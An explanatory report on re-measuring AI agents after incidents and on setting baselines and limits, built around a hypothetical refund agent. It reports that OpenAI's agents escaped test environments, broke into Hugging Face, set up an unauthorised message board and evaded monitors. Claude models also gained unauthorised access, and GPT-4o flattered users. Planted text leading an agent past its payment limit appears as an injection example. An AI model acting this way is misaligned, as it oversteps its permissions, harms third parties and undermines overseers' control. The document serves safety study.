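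Correcting real scoring mistakes can still bias the result if staff recheck only the decisions marked as errors. Suppose the team rechecks the 35 errors, finds that six were scoring mistakes and reports 29, which passes. If a check of the 965 decisions marked correct then finds eight missed errors, the right total is 37 and the model fails. The retailer should check both groups, apply any correction to the old model's results as well, and publish the original count beside the corrected one.

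Koch's paper doesn't test the ban in real projects, and the ban's effect would depend on what counts as a cycle. If the retailer could end one cycle on Monday and start another on Tuesday with a limit of 40, the ban would achieve nothing. If each cycle lasted three months, a badly chosen limit could keep a better model out of use for that long. The retailer could allow a new cycle at any time, as long as the team tests on fresh cases and the finance department approves the new limit before anyone sees the results.

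## What must be measured again after a serious incident?

After a serious incident, the operator has to work out which of its earlier claims was wrong. It may have underestimated how often harm occurs, its tests may have left out conditions that occur in live use, or a safeguard may have failed. Each problem calls for different measurements, and one incident can reveal more than one problem.

Suppose the refund agent tells a man his former wife's new address because his name is still on her account. Before launch, the retailer ran 3,000 test cases without a disclosure, so by the rule of three it was 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. This is the first disclosure in 10,000 live requests.

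### What one failure can show

One disclosure in 10,000 requests is a rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the upper limit. If the true rate were 0.1%, the retailer would expect about 10 disclosures in 10,000 requests, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about one in 2,000. The live record therefore supports the limit, provided somebody would have noticed any other disclosures. Only 16 or more disclosures would contradict the limit at the usual 5% level.

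The same incident would be evidence against a stricter claim, such as a promise by the retailer of no more than one disclosure in a million requests. If that rate held, the chance of seeing any disclosure in 10,000 requests would be at most about 1%.

The 0.1% limit also depended on the test cases resembling live requests. The retailer finds that 50 of the 10,000 live requests came from joint accounts, which have two names on them, but none of the 3,000 test cases did. If staff had picked the test cases at random from similar traffic, about 15 would have come from joint accounts, and the chance of getting none would have been less than one in a million. So the claim that the tests covered real conditions is false, and the 0.1% limit gives no information about joint accounts.

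The observed failure rate for joint accounts is one in 50, or 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 10.6%. The estimate is also biased because the retailer chose the category after seeing the failure, and any failure looks common if an investigator describes its circumstances narrowly enough. The retailer needs fresh cases from joint accounts to estimate the rate without this bias.

If a safeguard should have stopped the disclosure, the retailer has to test the safeguard too. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for basing deployment decisions on test evidence, distinguishes claims about rates from categorical claims. "The server never releases an address to anyone but its owner" is categorical, so one violation refutes it, however many requests the server handled correctly. Staff can test the repaired safeguard by sending it forbidden requests directly, without waiting for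 the agent to make a mistake.

When two safeguards fail together, the retailer should also reconsider how it combined their failure rates. Two independent safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time will both fail in 2% of cases. Without evidence of independence, Srivastava allows only a range for the joint failure rate, here from zero to 10%, because the two may miss the same requests. An incident that got past both is a good reason to test them together.

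### Why figures taken just afterwards mislead

Staff look harder for errors after an incident, so the number they find can rise even if the agent makes no more than before. For example, if the agent makes 200 harmful errors every month, and reviewers normally find 60% of them but find 90% in the month after the incident, the number found rises from 120 to 180.

Something similar happened among AI developers in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts two days later, and the earliest incident it reported dated from April, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. A chart of incidents by date of discovery would place that incident three months too late. The retailer can distinguish a real increase from the effect of closer scrutiny by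 having staff review a sample of decisions from before the incident with the same care.

Temporary restrictions usually make the figures look better. Suppose the retailer cuts the agent's limit from $200 to $50. Before the incident, the agent made 60 harmful errors on 6,000 requests below $50 and 140 on 4,000 larger ones. If it now handles only the small requests and makes errors on them at the same rate as before, its overall error rate falls from 2% to 1% even though the agent has not improved.

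Users change their behaviour as well. If customers with simple requests hear about the disclosure and phone instead, the agent might lose 2,800 requests that it would have handled correctly. The same 200 errors would then fall on 7,200 requests, raising its error rate from 2% to 2.8%. Fraudsters may also copy a trick they read about in the news. Srivastava points out that the rate of attempted misuse changes with the system and its controls, so a result holds only for the version and amount of effort tested.

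A better month also tends to follow a bad one, even if nobody does anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the true error rate stays at 2%, monthly checks of 1,000 cases will average 20 errors, but the worst of 12 checks will average about 27. A retailer that responds to its worst month will probably see errors fall by about a quarter in the next one, and may credit a new rule that had no effect. The retailer can avoid this mistake by comparing later months with the average for the year before the incident.

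The retailer should therefore test the failed safeguard immediately but wait before setting a new ordinary baseline from live traffic. In the meantime, it can run stored cases with the restrictions off and payments disabled. Customers can't react to this test, and the mix of requests stays the same.

### Which record the incident belongs in

Suppose fraudsters obtain 60 refunds in one month by telling the same story, on top of the usual 200 harmful errors. That month's error rate is 2.6%. If the retailer uses it as the baseline for its monthly check of 1,000 cases, the alarm threshold rises from 31 errors to about 38, and the check becomes less likely to detect an ordinary deterioration.

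The retailer can reasonably leave the 60 refunds out of the ordinary baseline if the refunds had an identifiable cause, the retailer has verified that the cause is gone, and it would exclude an unusually good period on the same grounds. An unexplained bad month should stay in the baseline, because it may be part of how the system normally varies.

The retailer must keep the refunds in the safety record, whatever it does with the baseline. If such a wave comes once a year at $200 a refund, a loss estimate that omits it is $12,000 a year too low. The retailer would then be setting the ceiling as if its worst losses never happened. Srivastava adds that a low average loss does not show that an organisation could withstand a severe one, so he requires a separate estimate for a severe but plausible case.

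Useful labels include the dates the incident began, ended and was discovered; whether a monitor, a person or a later review discovered it; the system version; and any restrictions in force. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving both technical context (what users and agents did and any changes to instructions or permissions) and organisational context (design decisions, documented safeguards and who approved what).

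They list as an open problem whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. The retailer can record one incident with 60 affected refunds, so that later analysts can count it either way.

The record should include near misses, too. If the server blocks 19 of every 20 wrongful disclosures, one completed disclosure suggests about 20 attempts. Recording the blocked attempts lets evaluators measure both how often the agent attempts a wrongful disclosure and how well the safeguard works. Legal reporting rules may not produce this information. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred, and that AI, unlike some other high-risk fields, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

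### R-BED's six stages

Srivastava proposes six stages for responding to a failure. Each stage has a gate, a condition the operator must meet before recording the stage as complete. The examples here apply the stages to the address disclosure.

| Stage | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|
| Discover | Record the disclosure and search past conversations for others |
| Reproduce | Make the agent disclose an address again, using a copy of the account |
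| Contain | Send all requests from joint accounts to staff |
| Fix | Make the server check who is asking before it releases an address |
| Verify | Have someone outside the team that made the fix try to obtain addresses |
| Learn | Add joint accounts to the standard test and withdraw the 0.1% limit for them |

For serious harms, the fix must be verified by people who didn't make it. The record must describe the fix as proposed until they have tested it. At the last stage, the operator has to change the evaluation itself, for example by adding a test or declaring old evidence invalid. Otherwise, the operator could repair one fault and keep trusting the tests that missed it.

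A fix also changes the system, so other measurements may no longer be valid. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence list the components it depends on. By default, a major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor one requires a new test, and a small patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. If the retailer adds a check to the server, it should also measure how often the check blocks legitimate customers.

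Srivastava describes a hypothetical refund agent that may not pay above a set limit. In three of 20 tests, text planted in a document leads the agent to attempt a larger payment. The operator adds a check on the server, and a reviewer from outside the team forces 60 attempts, all of which fail. The agent still tries to make the payments, so the fix improved the safeguard but did not change the agent.

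Even with zero failures in 60 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. That is within the 10% limit the operator had set for a small pilot, but 60 attempts are far too few to support a limit of 0.1%. The operator therefore allows only a restricted pilot for 30 days.

Srivastava acknowledges that none of this has been validated in practice. OpenAI has published some evidence for the last stage. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work for long periods on its own. Staff using the model internally saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests made it behave more safely in real use.

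### Four cases from AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped work after incidents, for between 11 days and several weeks. The table also includes an update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

| Case | What the company stopped | What it measured again | Who checked | What preceded the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The update | Sycophancy | OpenAI | Return to the previous version |
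| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Some research work; some training for two weeks; its largest training run until 28 August | Monitors, using records of the incident; models' tendency to attack nearby systems | OpenAI, CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | New security and safety requirements |
| OpenAI research model, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days | Whether agents could escape the research environment | OpenAI, using its own agents | Repairs, better monitoring and no internet access |
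| Anthropic's test incidents, reported July and August 2026 | Training of unreleased models for several weeks; some testing | Past transcripts; behaviour on tasks with no permitted solution | Anthropic, with a METR review planned | Announcement of new containment, monitoring and rules for outside testers |

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. Users found that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could begin restoring it within days. It later explained that its usual evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy to set against the good results. It promised to add a sycophancy test.

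### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an earlier repair that failed. At the start of the month, agents caused an outage by overloading an internal service. The security team made several fixes and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day the timeline records the rebuild, and broke into Hugging Face's systems a few days later.

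In R-BED's terms, OpenAI restarted before it had finished discovering the problem or adequately verified the fix. In late May, one internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant this was. If OpenAI had recorded the outage and the breach as a single incident, a later analyst could easily have overlooked the failed repair between them.

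The response to the breach was much broader. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It slowed down partly because it had also begun to suspect that Astra might reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity.

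OpenAI then tested its monitors on records of the incident, and reports that the system it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Monitoring failed mainly because the monitors it had in July were not running on these evaluations. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make a monitor better at catching this behaviour. If the system it tested included those improvements, its success on the same records is weak evidence of how it would handle a different incident.

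The company's tests should also have treated tasks that its models had never solved as a separate condition. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the 898 in the evaluation. They made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorised message board they had set up. A safety test made up only of solvable tasks could miss behaviour that appears when a model gets stuck.

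OpenAI therefore used the hardest tasks to build a new test, in which a model could try to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none, both without the usual production safeguards. Testing without these safeguards matters because the normal ChatGPT harness and instructions can reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. A test with the safeguards on would show how the released product behaves, but it might not show what the model would do if they failed.

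Astra's clean result is evidence about one known kind of failure. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of events, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's own review, according to OpenAI (2026). But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. Those dates include the breach but leave out the warning signs in May and the start of the failed repair. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

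OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It described many of the requirements but gave no numerical pass mark that an outsider could check. A new rule for the most severe kind of alert is more precise. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### The September pause

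OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. This condition depends on OpenAI's confidence, so nobody else could tell when the company had met it.

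The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found ways out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI also barred internet access for frontier training.

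This was a better sequence than in early July, because OpenAI attacked its own defences before restarting. But verifying a repair requires attacking the system again afterwards. OpenAI also said only that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may exist.

On 22 October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Under Srivastava's rules, OpenAI could record these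 weaknesses only as provisionally fixed until someone outside the repair team had tested the repairs.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of incident. In three cases that Anthropic reported on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, after an outside company's test environment had mistakenly given them internet access. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

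These differences affect what needs measuring again. Where the environment was misconfigured, the recorded test conditions were wrong. Anthropic would have to check the scores from those runs as well as the models' conduct, since a model with internet access might have looked up answers. In the institute's test, the internet access was intended, so the result is more direct evidence of how the model behaves with it. All these models were running without their cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often the models would fail for ordinary customers.

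Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured security exercise that a model cannot solve within the permitted scope. OpenAI had also found that tasks its models could not solve were a major source of trouble. An operator testing its agent should therefore include some requests that the agent cannot properly complete. For the refund agent, one might come from a customer who is owed $300 when the agent may pay only $200 and no reviewer is available.

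Anthropic announced that it would resume testing while its own review was still under way and METR's independent review was only planned, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It also announced changes to containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers and the transfer of 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Waiting for METR's review could have delayed safety tests as well as other work. Anthropic could still have asked an outside tester to check the new containment first, a much smaller job than reviewing the whole incident.

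## Should each new baseline replace the last one?

If the retailer compares each new version of the refund agent only with the version in service, small increases in errors can add up. Suppose it uses the one-point non-inferiority margin from the parallel run, and each update adds 0.5 points to the harmful-error rate. Every update is within the margin, so the retailer approves it. After eight updates, the rate has risen from 2% to 6%, and the agent makes 600 harmful errors a month instead of 200. If the monitor still catches 80% and reviewers correct all of those, 120 errors get through. They cost up to $24,000 a month, three times what the retailer had decided it could afford.

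If the retailer had compared each version with the original, it would have stopped by the third update, whose 3.5% rate was 1.5 points above the original 2%.

Larger tests make this decline easier to approve. An update that makes the system 0.5 points worse passes about 29% of the time with 2,700 cases and 80% of the time with 10,700. The larger test measures the loss more precisely, so it can more often show that the loss is below the one-point margin.

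### What to compare with

A rolling reference compares each version with its predecessor. Its main advantage is that it matches the retailer's decision about whether to replace its current system. The retailer can also run both versions on current requests. The weakness is that small losses add up across versions.

A team can prevent this by using a fixed reference, which means comparing every version with the original baseline. The FDA requires this for some medical devices. The manufacturer must compare its device with the version cleared before any changes under its change plan (quoted in RAPS, 2024). But a fixed reference doesn't protect later improvements. If a better model cuts the refund agent's error rate to 0.5% and a later one raises it to 2.5%, the later model is still within one percentage point of the original's rate.

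Comparing with the best version so far would protect that improvement, but the best recorded score is partly luck. If 12 versions all have a true error rate of 2%, and the retailer tests each on 1,000 cases, the best will make only about 13 errors. If the limit is set one percentage point higher, at 23 errors, an equally good new version would exceed it about 21% of the time. Eide and Holt describe a similar problem with limiting a robot to its worst score so far, since one faulty reading could restrict it permanently. They propose setting an extreme reading aside until a second reading or other evidence confirms it. The retailer could likewise recognise a new best version only after it has done well on fresh cases.

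An absolute standard, such as a maximum error rate of 3%, is the only one of these that directly limits harm to customers. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI system that analyses drug trials and keeps updating its own methods. The researchers set an absolute limit on its false-positive rate, and in 20 runs they deployed no version above the limit. But an absolute standard doesn't protect improvements either, since the refund agent's error rate could rise from 0.5% to 3% without breaking the rule.

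The table shows which update would first fail each comparison, assuming that the retailer knows the true error rates and allows a rise of exactly one point.

| What happens | Previous version | Original version | Best version so far | 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight updates each add 0.5 points to 2% | None | Third | Third | Third |
| Rate improves to 0.5%, then four updates each add 0.5 points | None | None | Third | None |
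| Rate improves to 0.5%, then one update raises it to 2.5% | That update | None | That update | None |
| Harder requests add 1.5 points to every version's rate; the next update changes nothing | None | None | None | That update |

The last row applies only if the retailer can still run the old versions on the harder requests. If it has only their old scores, it could mistake the effect of harder requests for a decline in the model.

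### The bio-creep study

Drug researchers call it "bio-creep" when regulators approve a series of drugs, each slightly worse than the last, until the newest is much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem in diagnostic software. At each time point, a manufacturer proposed a new version, and a policy determined whether it was approved, based on newly collected cases. They measured sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the software correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears. A version was acceptable if neither measure was more than five points below the reference and at least one was better.

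The study compared six policies. In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The two measures switched places with each update, so every two updates left both 1.25 points worse. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternately declined for ten and improved for ten. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final approved version. Specificity was similar.

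| Policy | Rule for approving a new version | Steady decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never approve one | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Approve every one | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Baseline | Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | Test against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | Test against every approved version, with a limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
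| BABR | As BAC, with more tests allowed after real improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset, which uses a rolling reference, lost about seven points of sensitivity when performance declined steadily. Baseline, which uses a fixed reference, avoided this loss but did worse when performance rose and fell. Once the software was much better than the original, Baseline would approve a version that had lost most of that improvement. An operator who doesn't know which pattern to expect can't safely rely on either comparison alone.

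BAC stands for "bad approval count". The policy counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, so it works much like a comparison with the best version so far. It guarantees that

expected bad approvals in a window of 15 time points ≤ 0.2

It does this by treating the 0.2 as a budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window. With monthly updates, the guarantee would allow at most one bad approval about every six years, on average.

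BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", also recognises benchmarks, which are approved versions shown to be better than the previous benchmark. It guarantees that

expected bad approvals / expected (1 + new benchmarks) ≤ 0.2

and sets a similar limit on bad benchmarks. A manufacturer that produces real improvements can therefore run more tests. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching between two similar versions.

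These guarantees slow down good updates. When every proposal was four points better than the approved version, average sensitivity over the simulation was 75.3% under BAC and 77.1% under Reset, although both ended at about 80%. When the manufacturer retrained the software on growing amounts of data, the policies that allowed updates also ended with similar sensitivity.

The guarantees also depend on the better of two versions staying better. In a simulation where this changed over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. Each simulation ran only 50 times, and none used a language model. The results are good evidence that bio-creep can happen under plausible approval rules, but the retailer can't use them to predict how fast its agent will decline. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much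 of the benefit of updates. They suggest a full review by experts every couple of years.

### Error budgets for many updates

*BRIDGE* (2026) examines the common rule of accepting an update whenever it scores higher on validation data. Across five datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same as the old model or worse. One reason is that developers use the same data to choose the most promising update and to measure its improvement.

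*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) divides one error budget among an unlimited series of updates. Update number k gets a share proportional to 1/k², so with a total budget of 5%, the first test may approve a bad update about 3% of the time and the eighth only about 0.05%. Under the sample-size formula for the parallel run, the eighth test would need about 2.3 times as many cases as the first.

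Balachandran's claim that this budget rules out bio-creep is true only in a narrow sense. The method is unlikely to certify any update that falls outside the tolerance. With a one-point tolerance, it could correctly certify all eight of the refund agent's updates and still leave the agent at 6%. In Balachandran's own experiments, the method certified some updates that caused small real losses, as intended.

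*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), a follow-up to the bio-creep study, presents a method that limits the average loss instead. The software may decline to make a prediction, at a fixed cost. If sending a refund request to staff costs $6, the average loss per request is at most $6 plus a margin chosen in advance, even if the updates are poor. This works when conditions change gradually and someone can establish the correct answer for a new sample in each period. It suits the refund agent fairly well, because staff can handle the requests the agent declines.

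### When an old baseline needs replacing

A baseline kept for years can become misleading. Suppose that 30% of the retailer's old test cases enter a new model's training data, and the model gets all of those right. If its error rate on unseen cases is 4%, its error rate on the old test cases will be 2.8%, only 0.8 points above the original agent's 2%. Testing on new cases would show the full 2-point increase.

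Customers' requests can also change so much that the old cases no longer represent them. Similarly, in Eide and Holt's scheme, a robot's surroundings can change beyond what its certified baseline covers.

*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) compares chest X-rays from Massachusetts General Hospital in each 30-day period with those from a reference period, October to December 2019. The resulting drift score combines the appearance of the images, information about how staff took them, and the outputs of a diagnostic model. The score rose rapidly in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and stayed high until the data ended in mid-2021, so it would have been little use for detecting further problems during that time.

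Merkow and colleagues then recalculated the score from January 2021 with October to December 2020 as the new reference, and it returned to its normal range. They recommend doing this after an audit and any necessary repairs, but the audit here was hypothetical. They describe the new reference as "restoring model stability", which their data do not show. The model became worse at detecting enlarged hearts in 2020 and did not recover. Over the same period, the share of X-rays taken from front to back, which make the heart look larger, rose from under 20% to over 40%. The lower drift score shows only that early 2021 resembled late 2020. If the hospital had changed the reference without an audit, the score would have stopped warning staff of a problem that still existed.

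The X-ray study also keeps the model that converts images into numbers unchanged, because retraining it would invalidate the reference period and every earlier comparison. The retailer should similarly avoid changing its grader and its reference at the same time. The study covers only one hospital and one unusually large disruption, so it gives little guidance on when a slower change justifies a new reference.

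### A combined rule

The retailer can get most of the advantages of these references by requiring every new version to pass three comparisons:

| Compare with | Test cases | Condition for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 2,700 recent requests, new for each update | Less than one point worse |
| Original version | 2,700 anchor cases, the same every time | Less than one point worse |
| Absolute limit | The same recent requests | Error rate below 3% |

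The anchor cases are a fixed set that the retailer never uses for development. The comparison with the original version catches a gradual decline, and the recent requests show whether results on the anchor cases still apply to current customers. For the absolute limit, the retailer could require the whole 95% interval for the error rate to be below 3%, which allows at most 63 errors in 2,700 cases. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would meet that condition about 90% of the time.

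The rule would still miss the second case in the earlier table, where the agent improves to 0.5% and then slowly gets worse. To catch this decline, the retailer can tighten the condition on the anchor cases once fresh cases have confirmed an improvement. It should not loosen the condition again just because later versions fail it.

The anchor comparison requires less work than its size suggests, because staff have already scored the original agent's decisions. If a new version makes the same decision in 90% of the cases, staff need to score only the other 270, which takes less than 23 hours. But later versions will probably differ from the original more often, which would require more anchor cases. If 6% of results flip instead of 3.4%, the retailer needs about 4,700 cases.

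Requiring all three comparisons also blocks some good updates. If a version is as good as both the original and its predecessor, it has about an 80% chance of passing each relative comparison and a 90% chance of passing the absolute limit. If the results were independent, it would pass all three only about 58% of the time. A retailer that finds this too strict can test each version on more cases, which is safer than dropping a comparison.

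*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that modify themselves. A new version must improve on the current one in at least one important respect and must not fall too far below a fixed reference on any protected ability. Requiring an improvement discourages change for its own sake, but the retailer couldn't insist on one if its supplier were about to withdraw the current model.

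Lonkar's proposal also covers replacing the fixed reference. The new reference must pass a "bridge test" against the old one, with its own limit on how much worse it may be. If every test reaches the right result, then

total loss since the original ≤ current margin + sum of all the bridge limits

If the current margin is one point and the retailer replaces its reference four times, with a bridge limit that allows a loss of 0.5 points each time, the agent could end up three points worse than the original. The retailer can instead choose a maximum total loss for the agent's lifetime and set the bridge limits so that they and the current margin stay within it. These losses can be added together only if every test uses the same measure and the same kind of cases, so after a change of rules the retailer has to rescore the old results first.

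Lonkar's method for setting sample sizes is much less practical. To have a good chance of approving an equally good version within a one-point margin, it requires about 390,000 cases, more than three years of the refund agent's traffic, not counting any extra cases for checking the grader. It needs so many because its formula allows for the worst possible variation in scores, whereas the paired test needs fewer because results rarely flip. Lonkar tested the scheme only in a statistical simulation, which showed that a comparison with a good reference can still fail if nobody checks the grader. When the automatic grader strongly favoured new versions, a policy that relied on it approved at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 trials, while the full scheme approved no harmful updates.

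### Protecting and replacing the anchor cases

To keep the anchor cases from becoming training material, someone outside the team should hold them and report only whether a version passed. Staff can use the recent requests for development after each test, since the next update will be tested on new ones.

Independent testing is even more important when an AI system helps write its own tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites research in which internal test results could stay favourable while performance on sealed tests got worse. External tests reduced the number of regressions.

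Reporting only a pass or a fail still gives the team some information each time. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes existing methods that round the reported results and use stricter standards to allow for repeated tests. It also introduces less conservative methods that account for how similar successive versions are. In the paper's experiments, these methods kept approvals of unacceptable updates under control and approved substantially more good ones. If the retailer simply divides a 5% error budget equally among eight expected updates, it needs about 3,800 anchor cases instead of 2,700.

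When the anchor cases have leaked or no longer resemble real requests, the retailer should create a new set and run at least one version on both sets before retiring the old one. It should also carry over known failures. Eide and Holt would require the next certification test to include every confirmed failure that led to a new baseline, and would keep the original logs unaltered. The new set should therefore include the joint account whose address the refund agent disclosed and the story that fraudsters used to obtain 60 refunds.

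### Preparing for the old model's withdrawal

The retailer may not always be able to run the original model. If it hosts a model itself, it can keep a complete copy. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) saved its data split, trained models and predictions, and later retrained five of the old models. All five matched the saved ones exactly. These were small models with 718 training examples, and a customer who rents a large model can't do the same.

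For a rented model, the retailer should keep the frozen configuration from the parallel run and save these results before the supplier withdraws the model:

- each anchor case, with the customer's account as it was before the agent acted
- the old agent's full replies, tool calls and payments, from at least three runs of each case
- the score for each decision, with the scoring rules and the grader's version
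- the monitor's score for each case

These records let the retailer compare any future version with the original on the anchor cases, but not on new kinds of request. If the retailer plans to admit business customers next year, it should write some business requests now and run the old model on them while it still can. The anchor set should also include plenty of cases whose correct answers are unlikely to change. If the return window later falls from 30 days to 14, cases that depend on that rule will no longer allow a fair comparison, because the retailer can't rerun the old model with the new instructions.

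A retailer that kept only the comparisons between successive versions could try to estimate the total change by adding them up, but their errors would add up too. With 2,700 fresh cases for each update, every comparison has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. After eight updates, the margin of error for the total is

0.7 × √8 ≈ 2 points

That is twice the loss the retailer was willing to accept. Comparing the eighth version directly with the original's saved decisions on 2,700 anchor cases would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points, even if 6% of the results had flipped.

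To return to an old version, the retailer needs a working system as well as saved results. Lonkar recommends keeping the earlier configuration, compatible tools and a snapshot of the agent's memory, and testing the recovery procedure in advance. None of this helps if the supplier has withdrawn the model, so the retailer also needs either another approved model or enough staff to take over. Restoring an old version doesn't recover money that the new one has already paid out.

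## How can permitted limits be kept stable during re-certification?

While the retailer compares versions and decides which to approve, the refund agent still needs a payment limit. If the latest measurements set that limit, it can keep changing even when the agent stays the same, because small samples vary by chance.

### A limit that follows every result

Suppose the retailer cuts its monthly check from 1,000 cases to 200 to save scoring time. If the agent makes at most five harmful errors in the check, it may pay up to $200 the following month, and otherwise only up to $50. The agent's true error rate stays at 2.5%, so it averages five errors per check.

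Its chance of passing is the sum, for k from 0 to 5, of

C(200,k) × 0.025ᵏ × 0.975²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

which comes to 0.616. The limit changes whenever a pass follows a fail or a fail follows a pass, so the chance of a change in any month is

2 × 0.616 × 0.384 = 0.473

The limit therefore changes nearly six times a year, and the agent spends 38% of its time at $50.

A larger sample doesn't help if the true error rate is at the threshold. With 1,000 cases and a maximum of 25 errors, the limit would change in 49% of months. If the true rate were 2%, the limit would change in 20% of months with the larger sample, down from 34%. The retailer can't know in advance whether its true rate is at the threshold or below it.

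Repeated checks also give a bad agent more chances to pass by luck. If its error rate doubles to 5%, the agent has a 6% chance of passing a given check, but a 54% chance of passing at least one in a year.

The limit can also change which cases staff see. Suppose 60% of requests are for $50 or less, and the agent errs on 1% of these and 11% of larger ones. With a $200 limit, the monthly check of 200 cases covers both kinds and the agent averages 10 errors, so it usually fails. With a $50 limit, the check covers only the small requests and the agent averages two errors, so it passes 98% of the time. The limit then returns to $200, and the agent usually fails again. The limit would change in 96% of months. The retailer can prevent this by having the agent keep deciding the larger requests without paying them, and by drawing the 200 cases from requests of every size.

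### Separate thresholds for lowering and restoring

Hysteresis means using different thresholds for lowering and restoring a limit. Suppose the retailer lowers the limit at 10 or more errors and restores it at three or fewer. At the constant 2.5% rate, the chance of lowering it in a given month, d, is 3.0%, and the chance of restoring it, r, is 26.1%. The long-run share of months with a change is

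2dr / (d + r) = 0.054

or one change every 18.6 months. The agent spends 10% of its time at $50 instead of 38%.

The drawback is a slower response to real deterioration. If the error rate doubles to 5%, the agent has a 55% chance of making 10 or more errors in a check, so the retailer needs 1.8 monthly checks on average to lower the limit, compared with 1.1 under the single threshold. The agent can therefore still pay $200 for about three more weeks while making twice as many harmful errors. An agent that loses its limit by chance, without having deteriorated, also takes 3.8 months on average to regain it.

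The threshold of 10 is statistically justified because it is the smallest number of errors in 200 for which the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 2.5%. If restoration required the whole interval to lie below 2.5%, the agent would need no errors in 200 cases, which an agent with a true rate of 2% would achieve about once in 57 months. Restoring at three errors is much more lenient, since three errors are compatible with a rate as high as 4.3%. With only 200 cases, the retailer has to accept either weak evidence for restoration or a very long wait.

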